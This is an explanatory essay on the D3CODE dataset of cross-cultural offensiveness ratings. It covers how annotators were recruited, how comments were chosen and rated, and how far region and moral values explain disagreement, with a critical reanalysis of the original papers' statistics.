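# D3CODE: a cross-cultural dataset of disagreement over offensive language

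## What the dataset contains and how it was built

D3CODE is a public dataset of 4,554 English-language online comments, rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries. The researchers also measured each rater's moral values. Aida Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google Research built the dataset with Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute and presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. Labelled datasets of this kind are used to train software that flags abusive comments and filters that keep chatbots from producing them.

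### Majority labels and the case against them

A developer usually gets such examples by showing each comment to several annotators, people paid to label texts. Their answers often differ, and the developer usually keeps only the majority label, the answer most of them gave. If three of five annotators call a comment offensive, the developer labels it "offensive" in the training data and discards the two dissenting answers.

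Voting makes sense if every comment has one correct label that people sometimes miss. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describes a family of methods that make this assumption, going back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. In these models, comment *i* has a hidden true label *z_i*, annotator *j* has a personal pattern of errors *a_j*, and the answer *y_ij* depends only on these two. An algorithm estimates the labels and the error patterns together, and any departure from the true label counts as the annotator's error.

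Offensiveness doesn't fit that model well. Two people can understand the same remark about religion and still differ on whether it offends, and it's hard to say which of them is wrong. Researchers who take this view, known as perspectivism, want datasets to keep each annotator's answer. Xu and Jurgens add that majority voting can overrule the annotators who know a subject best and leave minority views out of the data used to train AI systems.

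Some disagreement is noise, though. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A dataset that keeps every answer therefore includes careless answers as well as sincere ones, and its users need some way to tell them apart. Information about the annotators helps, because carelessness is a poor explanation when people who share a background or values differ from everyone else in the same direction.

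*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier research gathered too little of this information. Most of that research took place in Western settings and sorted people by age, gender or race, as if everyone in a group held the same values. This criticism seems fair for most of the field, but the paper cites exceptions. Salminen and colleagues (2018) and Lee and colleagues (2023) found that hate-speech ratings differ between countries, and Sap and colleagues (2022) linked toxicity ratings to annotators' beliefs about racism and free speech. D3CODE is new in combining many countries, many annotators for each comment, and a measure of each annotator's values.

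### One body of data, two papers

The same four researchers published two main papers on these data, *D3CODE* and a companion paper, and many of the statistics that circulate about D3CODE come from the companion paper. They first summarised the study at a 2023 workshop on online abuse. That summary, *Disentangling Disagreements on Offensiveness* (Davani, Diaz and colleagues, 2023), reported 4,295 participants, 14 fewer than the final count. A preprint of *D3CODE* (2024) went online on 16 April 2024. The companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), came out that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It tested statistically how far region and moral values account for the ratings, and cited the preprint for the data.

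The EMNLP paper mainly describes the dataset, and also analyzes how much groups of annotators agree among themselves. Its account of how the team built the dataset matches the FAccT paper's almost word for word. The FAccT paper adds a breakdown by country and some detail on how the team distributed comments among annotators.

### Recruiting the annotators

Davani and colleagues recruited annotators through an online survey panel instead of a dedicated annotation service. In an appendix to the FAccT paper, they explain that professional annotators have training and experience that may affect how they work, but most annotation platforms draw on a narrow range of cultures. They sorted countries into eight regions, loosely following a United Nations grouping, and picked two to four countries in each to get cultural variety, within the limits of where the panel could find people.

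Several quotas governed the intake:

- at least 500 people in each region and at least 100 in each country
- no more than 60% men, and no more than 60% women, in any region
- no more than 60% aged 18 to 30 in any region
- at least 15% aged 50 or over in any region

The last quota was set because older people take part less in online piecework, even though new technology affects them just as much. The gender quotas covered only men and women because asking people to identify as non-binary is unsafe in many countries. Annotators could still choose another option or decline to answer, and 41 did.

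The table below combines the country counts in the FAccT paper with age shares worked out from the regional counts in the EMNLP paper.

| Region | Countries (annotators) | Total | Aged 18–30 | Aged 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | Egypt (225), UAE (234), Qatar (57) | 516 | 52% | 15% |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India (444), Singapore (110) | 554 | 43% | 21% |
| Latin America | Brazil (237), Mexico (163), Argentina (149) | 549 | 55% | 13% |
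| North America | Canada (378), USA (173) | 551 | 48% | 21% |
| Oceania | New Zealand (333), Australia (184) | 517 | 31% | 26% |
| Sinosphere | Vietnam (221), China (176), Japan (100), South Korea (43) | 540 | 39% | 19% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nigeria (366), Ghana (164) | 530 | 60% | 10% |
| Western Europe | UK (305), Netherlands (138), Germany (109) | 552 | 47% | 22% |

Every region met the gender quotas, though Oceania came closest to missing them, with 59.4% women. South Korea and Qatar fell short of the country minimum, as both papers acknowledge. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America also missed the quota for people aged 50 or over, which neither paper mentions. Sub-Saharan Africa has 53 people in that group out of 530 (10%), including about six in Ghana, and Latin America has 71 out of 549 (13%). Sub-Saharan Africa also slightly exceeds the cap on the youngest group, at 60.4%.

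Davani and colleagues describe the pool as balanced across gender and age, but this overstates the balance in age. Participants from Sub-Saharan Africa are younger than those from Oceania, where 26% are 50 or over, so anyone comparing the two regions has to adjust for age before attributing a difference to culture.

All annotators also had to report high proficiency in reading and writing English. The team wanted to reproduce the usual conditions of commercial annotation, in which people around the world label English text whatever their first language. As a result, the annotators from Egypt or Vietnam are not a representative sample of their countries. The team also asked annotators to place themselves on a scale of socio-economic status, since status might correlate with English proficiency and confound comparisons between countries.

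### Choosing the comments

The comments come from two datasets that Jigsaw, a Google unit working on online abuse, released in 2018 and 2019. Jigsaw's annotators had judged toxicity, which means roughly whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. D3CODE's annotators judged offensiveness, a related but different concept. The team used the toxicity labels to help choose comments but did not include them as offensiveness ratings.

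Half of the 4,554 comments that D3CODE's annotators rated were chosen as likely to divide people. Jigsaw's data give each comment an average toxicity score from 0 to 1. A score near either end means that the original annotators agreed, and a score of 0.5 suggests that they were most divided. The team sampled comments so that their scores followed a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts about two thirds of them between 0.3 and 0.7. This half is labelled "random" in both the EMNLP paper and the released files, which is misleading because the sampling strongly favoured scores near 0.5.

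Another 40% of the items mention a social group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The team included these comments because online abuse often targets groups. Jigsaw had already marked such mentions by hand, so the team could select a balanced set.

The last 10% contain moral sentiment, language that praises or condemns in moral terms. The team found them with a classifier trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of 35,000 tweets with moral labels. The classifier flagged very few comments, and a balanced selection came to only 500.

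This selection makes D3CODE suitable for studying how people disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. An ordinary comment section contains many remarks that nobody minds and some that nearly everybody does, and the selection largely excludes both. The overall level of disagreement in the dataset also depends on the proportions of each type of comment. In the EMNLP paper, Davani and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the labels on each item averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups, 0.41 for the "random" half and 0.31 for those with moral sentiment.

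### The rating task

Each annotator rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the annotators also saw a note defining extremely offensive language as "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that uses fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half used their own understanding of the term. The note reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them. Most annotators finished in about 13 minutes, and the pay was above the market rate.

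Five of the 40 comments were attention checks, harmless sentences such as "Ditto to everything said here." The team excluded anyone who rated even one of them as offensive, along with people who finished too fast or too slowly or gave similar answers throughout. The last filter matters because an annotator who clicked "not offensive at all" 40 times would have passed every attention check. The checks catch only people who see offence where the four researchers saw none. Most of those people were presumably not reading, but a few may have been unusually sensitive. One check mentions a rebuttal by Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, which may not be a neutral subject everywhere. Neither paper gives the number of exclusions by region, so it's hard to tell whether the checks removed more annotators from some regions than from others.

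Annotators could also answer "I do not understand this message". Many annotation projects offer no such option or discard the answers, but Davani and colleagues checked who used it. Women chose it for about 5% of comments and men for about 3%. People aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people. Across regions, the rate ranged from 2% to 6%. The answer may mean that the reader was unable to understand the comment or that the comment makes no sense to anyone, and the two cases can't be reliably told apart from the data. The team left these answers out of the rest of its analysis, so it excluded a larger share of judgements from some groups than from others.

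Each person rated one fixed set of 35 comments, less than 1% of the collection, plus attention checks. At least three people from each of the eight regions rated each set, so every comment has at least 24 ratings. In total, 4,309 people gave about 150,800 ratings of these comments, an average of 33 per comment, or roughly four per region. One changed rating can therefore flip a region's majority label for a comment. Averages over the whole collection are much more stable.

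### The moral foundations questionnaire

After the ratings came the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2. It rests on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere draw on the same few basic moral concerns but weigh them differently from one culture and person to the next. The MFQ-2 covers six of these foundations:

- Care is concern about physical or emotional harm to others.
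- Equality is the wish that people receive equal treatment and end up with equal outcomes.
- Proportionality is the wish that rewards match merit or contribution.
- Authority is deference to legitimate leaders and the defence of tradition.
- Loyalty is cooperation with one's own group and competition with others.
- Purity is the avoidance of contamination and degradation, of the spirit as well as the body.

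The questionnaire has 36 statements. One of the care statements is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". The team combined each person's responses into one score from 1 to 5 for each of the six foundations, and these scores make up that person's value profile.

Davani and colleagues chose the MFQ-2 because its designers had developed and tested it across many cultures, and because it doesn't reduce morality to a single concern such as justice or harm. In the FAccT paper, Davani and colleagues acknowledge that another framework, such as the seven-dimension theory of morality as cooperation, might have given different results. Participants filled in the questionnaire last, after rating 35 mostly contentious comments, so it could not influence their ratings, but the comments may have affected their answers about harm or purity.

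### What is public

The data are in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, as three spreadsheet files. In the repository's README, Davani and colleagues describe them as follows:

| File | One row for each | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| raters.csv | annotator | anonymous ID, age, gender, self-reported socio-economic status, country, region |
| items.csv | comment | text, category (random, moral or social group), subcategory |
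| ratings.csv | rating | raw rating, binary rating |

Raw ratings run from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4, and −1 stands for "I do not understand". The binary rating converts 0 and 1 to "not offensive" and 2 or higher to "offensive". If five people rate a comment 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, the binary vote is three to two for "not offensive", although four of the five rated it above 0. Work that uses the binary column therefore loses these differences in degree before any votes are counted.

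The files are also a little less regular than the design suggests. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed D3CODE, keeping only comments with at least three annotators who had each rated ten or more. This left 139,379 ratings of 4,402 comments by all 4,309 annotators, an average of 31.7 ratings per comment with a large standard deviation of 16.6. The loss of 152 comments is odd, because requiring three annotators should remove nothing if every comment has at least 24 ratings. It is therefore worth checking the counts before starting any analysis that needs ratings from every region on every comment.

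The README's description of the annotator file omits the moral foundation scores, which set D3CODE apart from most similar datasets. The README's list of fields is probably just incomplete, because Maurer and colleagues, who were not on the original team, list moral foundations among the annotator characteristics that the dataset provides and used the scores in their models. The README also lists no field for whether an annotator saw the definition of extreme offensiveness. If the dataset lacks that field, outside researchers cannot separate the two halves of the experiment.

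## How ratings differ between regions, and what a region stands for

Annotators in some regions rated the comments as more offensive, on average, than annotators in others. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the differences between individuals. The eight regions are also only a rough guide to culture.

### Regional averages

In the FAccT paper, Davani and colleagues tested the regional differences with a mixed-effects regression. Some people rate everything high and some comments offend almost everyone, so the model gives each annotator and each comment its own baseline. Ratings still differed by region (F = 31.48, p < .001). The F value compares the variation between regions with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 would mean no regional effect.

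Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were highest in Arab Culture (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs among the eight regions, 25 differed significantly; at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only one or two. The exceptions were Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere; Western Europe and North America; and the Sinosphere and Oceania.

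The differences between regions are statistically significant but small. The average rating was highest in Arab Culture and lowest in Oceania, a gap of 0.39 points. Ratings varied much more within these regions, with a standard deviation of 1.48 in Arab Culture and 1.19 in Oceania. The gap is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations, and knowing a person's region helps little in predicting how they will rate a comment.

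The model also divides the total variation among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual annotators | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
| Differences between regions | 0.7% |
| Everything else, including differences between comments | 56.9% |

Individual differences account for about eleven times as much variation as country and region together. These differences include how people use the rating scale as well as what they value. One annotator may give a 4 only to the worst thing imaginable, while another gives it to any insult.

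Davani and colleagues call the cross-cultural differences "substantial", which is hard to reconcile with a regional share of 0.7%. A small shift in the average can still matter to a platform that applies one cut-off to millions of comments, because many of them will score close to it. The shift matters much less for predicting what a particular user will find offensive.

The reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues also found little sign of simple national differences. They replaced region with country, tested 816 possible effects at once, and used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. They ran the model separately on two random halves of the annotators. No country had an effect by itself in both halves. Egypt and China mattered only in combination with something else, such as an annotator's age or socio-economic status. The researchers describe the method as conservative,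 so they could have missed small but real national differences. But only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. Egyptian annotators' distinctive response to abusive words, for example, appeared in just one.

### What the controls and the definition changed

The regional groups differ in age and gender, which could have produced the gaps. Davani and colleagues therefore added age, gender and socio-economic status to the model, one at a time. Adjusting for age lowered the F value from 31.48 to 28.95, while adjusting for gender or socio-economic status raised it slightly, to 32.24 and 32.42. Adjusting for the type of comment barely changed it (31.16). None of these factors explains the regional gaps by itself, but the researchers don't report a model that includes them all. They also acknowledge that education and internet access may have affected who took part in each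 country.

People in different regions may also have understood the word "offensive" differently. The regional effect was smaller among the annotators who saw the definition (F = 15.22) than among those who did not (F = 18.95). Both values are well below 31.48 partly because each comes from half the data. Davani and colleagues report no test of whether the two values differ by more than chance, so it's uncertain how much the definition helped.

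The definition also covered only the top of the scale, "extremely offensive". Annotators had to decide for themselves what separates a 0 from a 1 or a 2. Much of the disagreement must lie among these low ratings, since regional averages were around 1. Fuller instructions might have narrowed the gaps between regions further.

### Which comments divide people most

Annotators disagreed most about comments that mention social groups and least about comments with moral sentiment. *D3CODE* reports a standard deviation for each type of comment. These figures almost certainly describe the binary labels, offensive or not, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.5, whereas the full ratings have standard deviations above 1. If so, the 0.47 for social groups means that about one annotator in three disagreed with the majority. The 0.41 for the "random" half means that about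 one in five did, and the 0.31 for moral sentiment about one in nine.

The result for social groups is striking because the team chose the "random" comments for their likely disagreement but did not choose the group mentions that way. Comments about Christians, Jews, Muslims, transgender people, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people also tended to split the regional majorities more than the "random" comments did. The low figure for moral sentiment is easier to misread, because many of those comments may be so mild that few people anywhere would object to them.

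### Who chose "I do not understand"

Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments. The rate was 4% in the Indian Cultural Sphere, 3% in Arab Culture and Latin America, and 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. *D3CODE* suggests that the rates may differ because the comments were all in English. But trouble with English should produce the opposite pattern, since the countries where most people grow up speaking English are in the regions with the highest rates.

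The mix of men and women explains little of the four-percentage-point gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa. Women made up 59% of annotators in North America and 41% in Sub-Saharan Africa, but they chose the answer only about two percentage points more often than men, which would produce a gap of less than half a percentage point.

Differences in willingness to admit confusion seem a better explanation. Participants had to claim high proficiency in English, and those working in a second language may have been reluctant to contradict that claim in a paid task. Native speakers had less reason to worry about this, and they are probably better at recognising when a comment makes no sense to anyone.

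*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. It introduced CREHate, a dataset of posts that people in five English-speaking countries labelled as hate speech or not. American annotators answered "I don't know" about 3% of the time, compared with roughly 6% in the other four countries. The Americans were all "Masters", a status Amazon Mechanical Turk gives to experienced workers, and Lee and colleagues suspect that such workers avoid the answer. Familiarity also mattered, as Australians chose "I don't know" for 14% of South African posts but only 5% of Australian ones. But familiarity can't be the main factor in D3CODE, because North Americans had trouble with comments about Trump supporters and American attitudes to abortion.

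Extra guessing by annotators outside the West can't account for the regional gaps. Skip rates differ by at most four percentage points, so even if annotators elsewhere guessed where Westerners skipped, and every extra guess were wrong by the full four points of the scale, a region's average would move by only 0.16.

### The comment about transgender athletes

*D3CODE* uses three comments to illustrate how much a dataset could depend on where its annotators live. In one, the commenter complains about transgender athletes and students, writes "This is what feminism gets you in society", and says that this was unheard of 20 years earlier. Most annotators in Arab Culture, Latin America, North America and Oceania called the comment offensive, while most in the Indian Cultural Sphere, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not.

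It's hard to find a cultural pattern in this. North America and Western Europe are on opposite sides, although their overall ratings do not differ significantly, and the same is true of Oceania and the Sinosphere. The annotators also gave no reasons, so one may have objected to hostility towards transgender people and another to the subject coming up at all.

The other two comments also split the regions four to four, but the groups differ. One asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The other mocks Trump supporters for defending a Christian whom it calls a child predator. Latin America is on the "offensive" side for all three comments, and the Sinosphere and Western Europe never are. This fits the average ratings of Latin America and the Sinosphere.

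Neither paper works out how often such splits would happen by chance, but the calculation is short. Suppose that culture makes no difference and that every annotator has an even chance of calling a comment offensive. With three annotators in each region, each regional majority is then a coin toss. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes, and 70 of them are four-four splits:

P(four to four) = C(8,4) / 2⁸ = 70 / 256 ≈ 27%

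A four-to-four split is most likely to arise by chance when each annotator has an even chance of saying "offensive". If that chance is one in three, which is closer to the average for comments about social groups, the probability of such a split falls to about 10%. D3CODE has roughly 1,800 such comments, so chance alone would still split about 170 of them four to four. The team chose its examples from the whole collection because they showed the highest disagreement between regions, so it could have found similar ones even if culture had no effect.

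The three comments are therefore weak evidence of cultural difference. They would be much stronger evidence if the annotators within each region had all agreed, because under the even-chance assumption all eight groups of three would be unanimous only once in 65,536 times. The ratings are public, so anyone can check whether they agreed. The regression is better evidence because it draws on nearly 19,000 ratings per region, so a few unusual annotators can't sway it much.

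### Does a region stand for a culture?

Researchers often group countries for practical reasons. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a dataset about offensive gestures in 85 countries, uses United Nations subregions because collecting separate annotations for every country would have been too complex. D3CODE's regions are broader, and some combine countries whose annotators gave very different ratings.

The Indian Cultural Sphere contains India and Singapore. Davani and colleagues report that India's average rating was above 1.2, while the region's average was below Latin America's 1.13. Indians make up 80% of the region's annotators, so Singapore's average must have been below about 0.9, much closer to Oceania's than to India's. Ratings also differ between countries in Latin America. Brazil and Argentina both averaged above 1.2, which implies that Mexico averaged below 1.

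China had the lowest average rating, under 0.6. Without it, the rest of the Sinosphere would average about 0.9 or more and would no longer tie with Oceania for the lowest regional average. Davani and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Chinese norms about language or something unusual about this group of annotators. Two thirds of the Chinese annotators were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since adjusting for it barely changed the regional result. The researchers still found differences between regions when they repeated the analysis without China.

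The Indian Cultural Sphere and the Sinosphere are also the only two regions whose annotators did not agree with one another significantly more than with annotators from other regions. This is consistent with these labels combining people who have little in common.

D3CODE sorted annotators by country of residence, so an Indian engineer in Dubai would count towards Arab Culture. Of the 516 annotators in this region, 291 live in the United Arab Emirates or Qatar, where most residents are foreign nationals. The published description of the data lists no field for nationality, so it's hard to know how many of these annotators are foreign nationals.

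Davani and colleagues also tried measures of national culture in place of region. One scores how "WEIRD" a country is (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) by how closely it resembles the United States. Annotators in countries more like the United States gave lower ratings, but the result was not significant (p = .18) until the researchers removed China (p = .005). With only 21 countries, a finding that depends on leaving one out is fragile, especially since the researchers had already seen that China was unusual.

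D3CODE also compares ratings with six dimensions of national culture devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Four were significantly associated with higher ratings: avoidance of uncertainty, individualism, "femininity" and short-term orientation. The result for individualism fits poorly with the WEIRD comparison, because Western countries tend to be individualistic and their annotators tended to give lower ratings. The paper's discussion section covers the other three dimensions but not this one. Six dimensions are a lot to test on 21 countries, so these associations are better treated as ideas for further study.

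All of these comparisons are limited by who was sampled, because every annotator belonged to an online panel and reported reading and writing English well. Much of Canada's population reads and writes English well, but in Egypt or Vietnam this requirement probably favours people who are more educated and more exposed to foreign media than their compatriots. If such people have more in common across borders, D3CODE may understate the differences between whole populations. It could also exaggerate some differences if the panel reached different social classes in different countries.

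In both papers, the researchers concede that the annotators may not represent their regions, but say they set out to study how bias enters AI systems when companies pay English speakers around the world to label English text. That is a fair defence of the design, but it limits the conclusions. The data support the claim that a labelling project will get somewhat different answers from English speakers in Cairo and in Auckland, but don't establish that Arab culture is more sensitive to offence. The FAccT paper's abstract nevertheless describes some regions as more sensitive. Because the annotators came from a survey panel, they may also differ from the people who usually do this work.

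### Comparison with CREHate and Multi3Hate

Two smaller datasets define nationality more strictly. For CREHate, Lee and colleagues accepted only nationals who lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) applied similar rules but relaxed the residence requirement for India and China when recruits ran out. It also was not limited to English. Each annotator judged memes in their native language, after native speakers had checked the translations.

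Both teams collected at least five judgements per item in each country and took the majority judgement. They then compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of five annotators. D3CODE's three examples lack this check.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, USA | China, Germany, India, Mexico, USA |
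| Items on which all five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Average agreement between random groups | 81% | 79% |
| Closest pair | Australia and UK, 83.7% | USA and Germany, 78% |
| Most distant pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | USA and India, 67% |

Random groups disagreed on about a fifth of the items, so most of the disagreement between two countries would exist even if nationality made no difference. Nationality adds about two percentage points on average in CREHate and five in Multi3Hate. For the most distant pairs of countries, it adds seven and twelve points, respectively. This fits D3CODE, where countries differ but individuals differ far more.

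Singapore was the outlier in CREHate, which is a reason not to group it with Oceania just because their average ratings in D3CODE are similar. Annotators in two countries can label the same share of posts as hateful and still pick different posts. But Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through a different platform from everyone else, so they can't fully separate the effects of country and platform.

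In Multi3Hate, Chinese annotators called 63% of the memes hateful, the highest share of the five countries, and Americans called 51% hateful, the lowest. The tasks differ, since Bui and colleagues asked about hate speech and showed the Chinese annotators memes in Mandarin. Still, these results make it risky to interpret D3CODE's low Chinese ratings as a sign of general tolerance of offensive language.

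Multi3Hate also has better evidence that transgender issues divide countries than D3CODE's single comment. Its LGBTQ+ category, made up of memes about transgender people, had the lowest agreement of any category, at 61% on average. The United States and China agreed on only 42% of these memes. The category uses only three background images with different captions, so the exact percentages could change with a wider selection.

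## What annotators' moral values explain

Ratings differ much more between individual annotators than between countries or regions. Davani and colleagues measured annotators' moral values to try to explain these individual differences. They found that people who score higher on care, and to a lesser extent on purity, tend to rate comments as slightly more offensive. However, the data do not support the FAccT paper's claim that values matter far more than geography.

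### The argument for measuring values

A December 2023 preprint of the FAccT paper gives the argument most fully. Davani and colleagues start from the premise that calling a comment offensive is a moral judgment, because it separates right ways to speak from wrong ones. Moral values differ between cultures and between people who share a culture, so they should explain some of the disagreement both between regions and within them.

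The dataset supports the premise about values. Scores on all six moral foundations differ by region. The differences are largest for purity (F = 203.55) and loyalty (F = 158.30) and smallest for equality (F = 13.37) and care (F = 34.48). Scores also vary considerably within each region.

Rating a comment's offensiveness is less obviously a moral judgment. People can find a comment crude without thinking it wrong, or think a politely worded opinion is deeply wrong without finding it offensive. The definition that half of the annotators saw was also as much about manners as morals. If offence is often a question of manners, moral values should predict the ratings only weakly.

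### Do values carry the regional differences?

Davani and colleagues tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. As an invented example, suppose people in one region score half a point higher on care than people in another, and each extra point on care goes with a rating 0.2 points higher. Care then accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points of the gap between the two regions' ratings.

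After finding that ratings differ by region, Davani and colleagues checked that each moral foundation also differs by region. They then modeled the ratings using region and one foundation at a time. They report that two of the six foundations, care (−0.034, p < .001) and purity (−0.007, p = .004), significantly mediate the relationship between region and ratings. Purity differs much more between regions than care does, but it is more weakly linked to the ratings.

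It's hard to tell what these two figures compare. A mediation effect normally describes the difference between two conditions, but eight regions form 28 pairs. According to the paper's appendix, the team first averaged each annotator's ratings, and every region had equal numbers of annotators on each set of comments. The appendix doesn't specify which regions the team compared, or how it combined several comparisons into one figure. The minus sign may only reflect the order of the comparison.

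The figures are small in any case. If they are in points on the rating scale, care would account for less than a tenth of a gap the size of the one between Arab Culture and Oceania (0.39), and purity for about 2%.

A single figure also doesn't show how the relationship between values and ratings differs by region. Higher care and purity scores went with higher ratings in most regions, most strongly in Arab Culture, but with lower ratings in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the unusual Chinese data. Leaving China out strengthened both mediation effects, to −0.043 for care and −0.015 for purity, but they don't report whether the reversal disappeared among the remaining Sinosphere annotators, from Japan, South Korea and Vietnam.

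These data can't establish causation, even though the statistic's full name is "average causal mediating effect". The study measured annotators' values rather than assigning them, so religion, education or politics could have shaped both their values and their ratings. Testing one moral foundation at a time leaves a similar problem, because people who score high on one often score high on others, and some of purity's small effect may be due to care.

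### Country averages and personal values

A high care score could matter because the annotator comes from a country where most people score high, or because the annotator stands out from compatriots. To separate the two, Davani and colleagues split each score into a country average and a personal deviation:

Care of annotator *i* = average care in *i*'s country + *i*'s deviation from that average

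For example, someone who scores 4.5 in a country that averages 4.2 has a country part of 4.2 and a personal part of 0.3. Each coefficient below is the change in rating associated with one extra point on the corresponding part.

| | Personal deviation | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.14 (p < .001) | 0.27 (p = .087) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p < .001) | 0.05 (p = .530) |

Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend primarily on people's own values rather than their countries' norms, but the table doesn't show this. For care, the country coefficient is nearly twice the personal one. It isn't statistically significant because it is estimated from 21 countries, whereas the personal coefficient is estimated from 4,309 people. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58 for the country coefficient, so the country average might have no effect, or an effect four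 times as large as the personal one.

The description of the model adds a further complication. According to the text, the team entered each annotator's full care score and the country average, but it interprets the 0.14 as the effect of the deviation. A little algebra shows how the two versions relate, with *p* for the personal effect and *c* for the country effect:

*p* × (score − country average) + *c* × country average = *p* × score + (*c* − *p*) × country average

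The personal effect of care is 0.14 in both versions. If the team entered the full score, the reported 0.27 is the country effect minus the personal one, so the country effect is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. In both cases, the country estimate for care is larger than the personal one.

### Are values "far more important" than region?

In the abstract of the FAccT paper, Davani and colleagues write that moral values play a "far more important role" than geo-cultural distinctions. The preprint reported the same mediation results and the same split, but in its abstract they called the role of values "crucial" without ranking it above geography.

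The stronger claim seems to depend on the large share of variation, 39.5%, that lies between individuals. That share covers everything that makes one annotator's ratings differ consistently from another's, including sense of humour, experience of online arguments, mood on the day and habits in using a five-point scale. The paper doesn't report how much of that share the moral foundations explain.

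By a rough estimate from the published coefficients, personal differences in care would explain about 1% of the variance in the ratings and differences in purity 0.1% to 0.2%, whereas country and region explain 3.6%. The estimate assumes that personal scores on each value have a standard deviation of one full point, which is generous for care because most people score high on it. Care's coefficient of 0.14 then adds about 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to a total variance of somewhere between 1.4 and 2.2, judging by the standard deviations for Oceania and Arab Culture.

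This estimate counts only effects that are the same for every comment. Someone who scores high on care might react strongly to a cruel joke and not at all to swearing, and an average over 35 comments would mostly miss that difference. Values could therefore matter more than the estimate suggests, but neither paper tests whether they do.

### Could answering habits explain the link?

Some people tend to give high ratings on any scale. They would rate comments as more offensive and also score higher on moral values, even if the two were unrelated.

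The questionnaire is open to this problem. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists all 36 statements of the MFQ-2, and a higher answer to any of them means a higher score. Many questionnaires reverse some statements so that a habit of choosing high answers cancels out. Because survey researchers had warned them of problems with the older agree-disagree format, Atari and colleagues replaced it with a scale from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". This wording may discourage people from agreeing out of politeness, but the scale closely resembles the one D3CODE uses for rating comments.

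A strong habit of giving high answers would make scores for equality and proportionality rise together, even though one principle favours equal incomes and the other favours more money for people who work harder. Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 between the two scores across 19 countries, which suggests that the habit is usually modest. But the correlation ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates supplied nearly half of D3CODE's annotators from Arab Culture, where the link between values and ratings was strongest. Real differences in values could also produce this variation between countries, for example if social norms in some of them encourage people to support both principles.

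The mediation results are evidence that answering habits don't explain everything. A general preference for high answers should affect all six foundations. Loyalty and authority differ greatly between regions, so if habits were the whole explanation, they should also have mediated the regional differences, but only care and purity did so significantly.

A simple check would be to subtract each person's average across the six foundations from their care score and test whether the result still predicts the ratings. Neither D3CODE paper reports doing this. Removing people who give the same answer to everything would help less, since someone can favour high answers without always choosing the same one. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, nevertheless plan to exclude anyone whose 36 answers barely vary. D3CODE's filter for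 uniform answers probably applied to the comment ratings and not the questionnaire.

One of the six purity statements is "It upsets me when people use foul language like it is nothing." People who agree with it can be expected to give vulgar comments higher ratings, so the link between purity and offence is partly built into the questionnaire. The link is notably weak despite this overlap. Annotators also answered the questionnaire after the rating task, which could have strengthened the link further.

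### Six groups with similar values

*D3CODE* also sorts annotators into groups with similar value profiles and checks whether the members of each group agree about the comments. The paper calls the sorting method "K-nearest neighbors", but that method normally classifies a new case using the most similar cases with known labels, and doesn't form groups of its own.

The appendix describes a method much closer to k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team compared different numbers of clusters by the average squared distance between annotators and their centres, and chose six because adding more reduced this distance only slightly.

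The clusters differ largely in how strongly their members agreed with the questionnaire as a whole. Members of cluster 0 agreed most with all six foundations, and most of them live in the Indian Cultural Sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab Culture. Members of cluster 3, the smallest, agreed least with most foundations and come mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. Agreement was generally higher in clusters 2 and 5 than in clusters 1 and 4, although cluster 2 scored low on purity.

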